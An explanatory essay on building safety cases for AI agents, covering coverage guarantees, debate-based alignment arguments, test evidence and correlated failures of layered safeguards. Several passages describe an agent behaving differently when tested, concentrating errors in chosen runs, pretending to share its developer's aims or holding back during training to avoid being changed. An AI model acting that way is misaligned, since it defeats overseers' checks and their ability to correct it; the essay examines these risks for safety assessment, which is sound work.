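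| Further claim | Evidence it needs | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is bounded | Complete runs checked against the list of harms, attempts by outside experts to make the agent fail, and limits on what it can access | Withdraw the agent after any serious harm, or after a near miss of a kind not on the list |
| The labels are sound | Experts relabelling a sample, and planted errors to see how many the labellers catch | Correct the labels and recalibrate if the error rate exceeds its allowance |
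| Deployment matches calibration | Random audits of real requests, and logs of the model version, prompt and tools | Recalibrate after any change to these, or if audited coverage falls below 95% |
| Behaviour does not depend on being tested | A comparison of tests with randomly chosen real requests, using the same grading | Stop the agent from acting alone if it does worse in real use |
| The employee responds correctly | Questions with known answers, mixed in with the agent's real ones | Restrict the agent to reversible actions if wrong answers exceed their allowance |

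Recalibration is appropriate when new labelled data can correct a threshold that no longer fits. If new data can't solve the problem, as when the agent behaves differently under test or causes a kind of harm that nobody listed, withdrawal is appropriate instead. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor the system continuously and revoke its certification if new evidence invalidates the safety case.

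Four of these claims reduce the 95% figure if they are only approximately true. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong, changes in the requests cost up to three percentage points of coverage, the agent behaves differently from how it did under test on 1% of requests, and employees answer wrongly on 2%. If the agent's tools work, the share of requests that end in the correct action is then at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.85

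In the worst case, the problems all affect different requests, and up to 1,800 of the 12,000 requests could go wrong. Most of these errors would probably be trivial, such as booking the wrong meeting room, but the coverage result can't establish that.

The claim about harm is much harder to support. To keep the chance of serious harm over 12,000 requests to about 1%, the agent can cause harm on no more than about one request in 1.2 million. A clean record on 400 requests certifies only that the expected harm rate is at most 0.25%, which would allow harm on 30 requests in three months. By the rule of three, 95% confidence in the required rate would take 3.6 million clean requests, or about 75 years of this company's work.

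Most of the assurance about harm therefore has to come from measures other than sampling. The company could deny the agent access to payments, keep backups that it can't delete, and hold outgoing email long enough for someone to recall it. No single wrong action could then easily cause serious harm, and an error rate of several per cent might be acceptable.

### When errors are affordable

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a whole safety case on a bounded error rate. Their agent does AI research inside an AI company, working in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the risk is that it sabotages the research by producing false results. Its developers train it through debate, in which one AI system challenges another's answer and a judge decides which argued better. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest answers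 are easier to defend than false ones. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The error rate will not rise above a limit ε during deployment, because training continues.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

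The second claim is similar to a coverage guarantee. The third replaces exchangeability with continued training, which is meant to correct the agent as its tasks change. The fourth connects errors to harm, which a coverage result does not do.

To support the fourth claim, a developer would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires and show that the agent can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in only about one run in nine million. But an agent with the same error rate could instead take ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the others, which would sabotage 10% of runs.

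Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent uses its errors to do as much damage as possible. They also reset the datacentre after every run so that errors can't build up from one run to the next. But an agent could still concentrate its errors in a few runs by deciding at random when to misbehave, so a developer would have to bound the number of errors in each run, not just the average across runs.

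This safety case works only in a low-stakes setting, where it takes many bad actions to do great harm. Buhl and colleagues define low stakes by the product ρ × k, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next correction. If a wrong calendar entry costs at most £50 and the company checks the office agent after every 200 requests, no more than £10,000 is at risk between checks, even if every entry is wrong. If the agent can make a £500,000 payment, a single request puts £500,000 at risk, even though the agent could have 95% coverage in both cases.

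In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The third claim also fails, because continued training corrects errors after they happen and so can't stop an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do great harm. The developer would need a guarantee that the agent isn't just pretending to share the developer's aims.

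Buhl and colleagues think even the low-stakes argument is not yet strong. Among other gaps, nobody has a reliable way to show that a model didn't hold back during training to avoid being changed. For high-stakes settings, they suggest using debate to check possible actions before the agent takes one, which would help with the third claim but only partly with the fourth.

### Does statistical evidence strengthen the argument?

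Researchers disagree about how much weight a safety case should give to measured failure rates. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) give these rates a central role in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. They argue that nobody can prove a household robot or self-driving car safe in every situation, and that simulation tests may underestimate the risk. They say developers should instead prove that the expected failure rate in actual use is below a set threshold, such as one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. This is more realistic than complete proof, but it requires a good model of the situations the system will meet.

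Kaur calculates when a test without failures is informative. Suppose the company thinks its office agent causes harm on either 1% or 0.5% of requests. The probability of a clean test at the higher rate, divided by the probability at the lower rate, is

((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))ⁿ

With n = 400, this is about 0.13, so a clean test is 7.5 times as likely if the lower rate is true, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean test is only 2% more likely at the lower rate, so the company has learned almost nothing.

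Testers can learn more from tests that a dangerous agent would usually fail and a safe one would usually pass. If the dangerous agent fails 90% of the time and the safe one 10%, a single pass is nine times as likely from the safe agent, which makes it stronger evidence than the 400 clean requests. But someone has to measure the 90% on an agent known to be dangerous, and the figure would be misleading if the agent under test recognised the test. Kaur also shows that a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption that links the two settings.

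Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that most safety cases for AI rely too much on tests at the point of deployment. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has considered and rejected risk cases.

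AI adds another difficulty because the system and the evidence keep changing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume that the system is fairly stable, the evidence is stable and people manage any changes. When AI tools select or summarise the evidence, a safety case can look coherent even if nobody involved understands it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the person who approves a system should demonstrate that they understand the argument, meaning that they can explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The safety case should also list its simplifying assumptions and justify each as true enough for the decision. For the office agent, exchangeability would be one of the main assumptions.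 Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tested whether it measures the understanding of real decision-makers.

According to Kaur's calculation, a coverage result strengthens the part of a safety case that concerns frequent errors. If a company also cites the result to support a claim about rare disasters, the citation may weaken the case, because it could lead a reader to think the company has evidence for that claim when it doesn't.

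### Layers that fail together

A company that can't make any single safeguard reliable enough may combine several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm requires all ten to fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if all ten always fail together.

Suppose the office agent's two safeguards are its calibrated help trigger and an AI reviewer that checks each action before the agent takes it. Each misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses were independent, 1% of harmful actions (0.10 × 0.10) would be missed by both.

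But some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmful actions, 1,000 look innocent, and that each safeguard misses 55% of these and 5% of the other 9,000. Each still misses 550 + 450 = 1,000 actions, or 10%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the number that get past both safeguards is

1,000 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 9,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 302.5 + 22.5 = 325

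The joint failure rate is 3.25%, more than three times what the company would calculate by assuming independence. In general,

P(both fail) = P(the first fails) × P(the second fails, given that the first has failed)

The last factor here is 32.5%, not 10%. Separate tests of the two safeguards can't reveal this, so the company has to estimate it by testing the reviewer on harmful actions that the help trigger missed.

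Yang measured this effect with 560 actions that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. Pairing one judge with a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

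Yang's results suggest combining safeguards that work in different ways, but they don't show that rules and judges always fail independently. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a group they were not designed for. The tests also included no attacker trying to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of the rules would catch.

Using different models is a weaker form of variety. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Recent experiments with AI-written code had the same result. In one, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

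A safeguard's accuracy when tested alone can also be a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that had got past any combination of three AI judges, because the judges were already catching nearly all the same cases.

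Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether a request for human review counted as a success or a miss, and each change favoured the judge that deferred more often. This choice matters for the office agent because its help trigger only asks a person, so the joint failure rate should include the employees' wrong answers.

Correlation has the opposite effect when every part of a system has to work, as in the two-stage security systems that Li studied. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate guarantees that an agent's plan follows its instructions and policies, that the agent is operating in conditions it was certified for, and that it carries out the plan safely. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.95, all three hold with probability at least 0.85. Shared failures could only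 raise that probability, and the same is true of the office agent's 85%.
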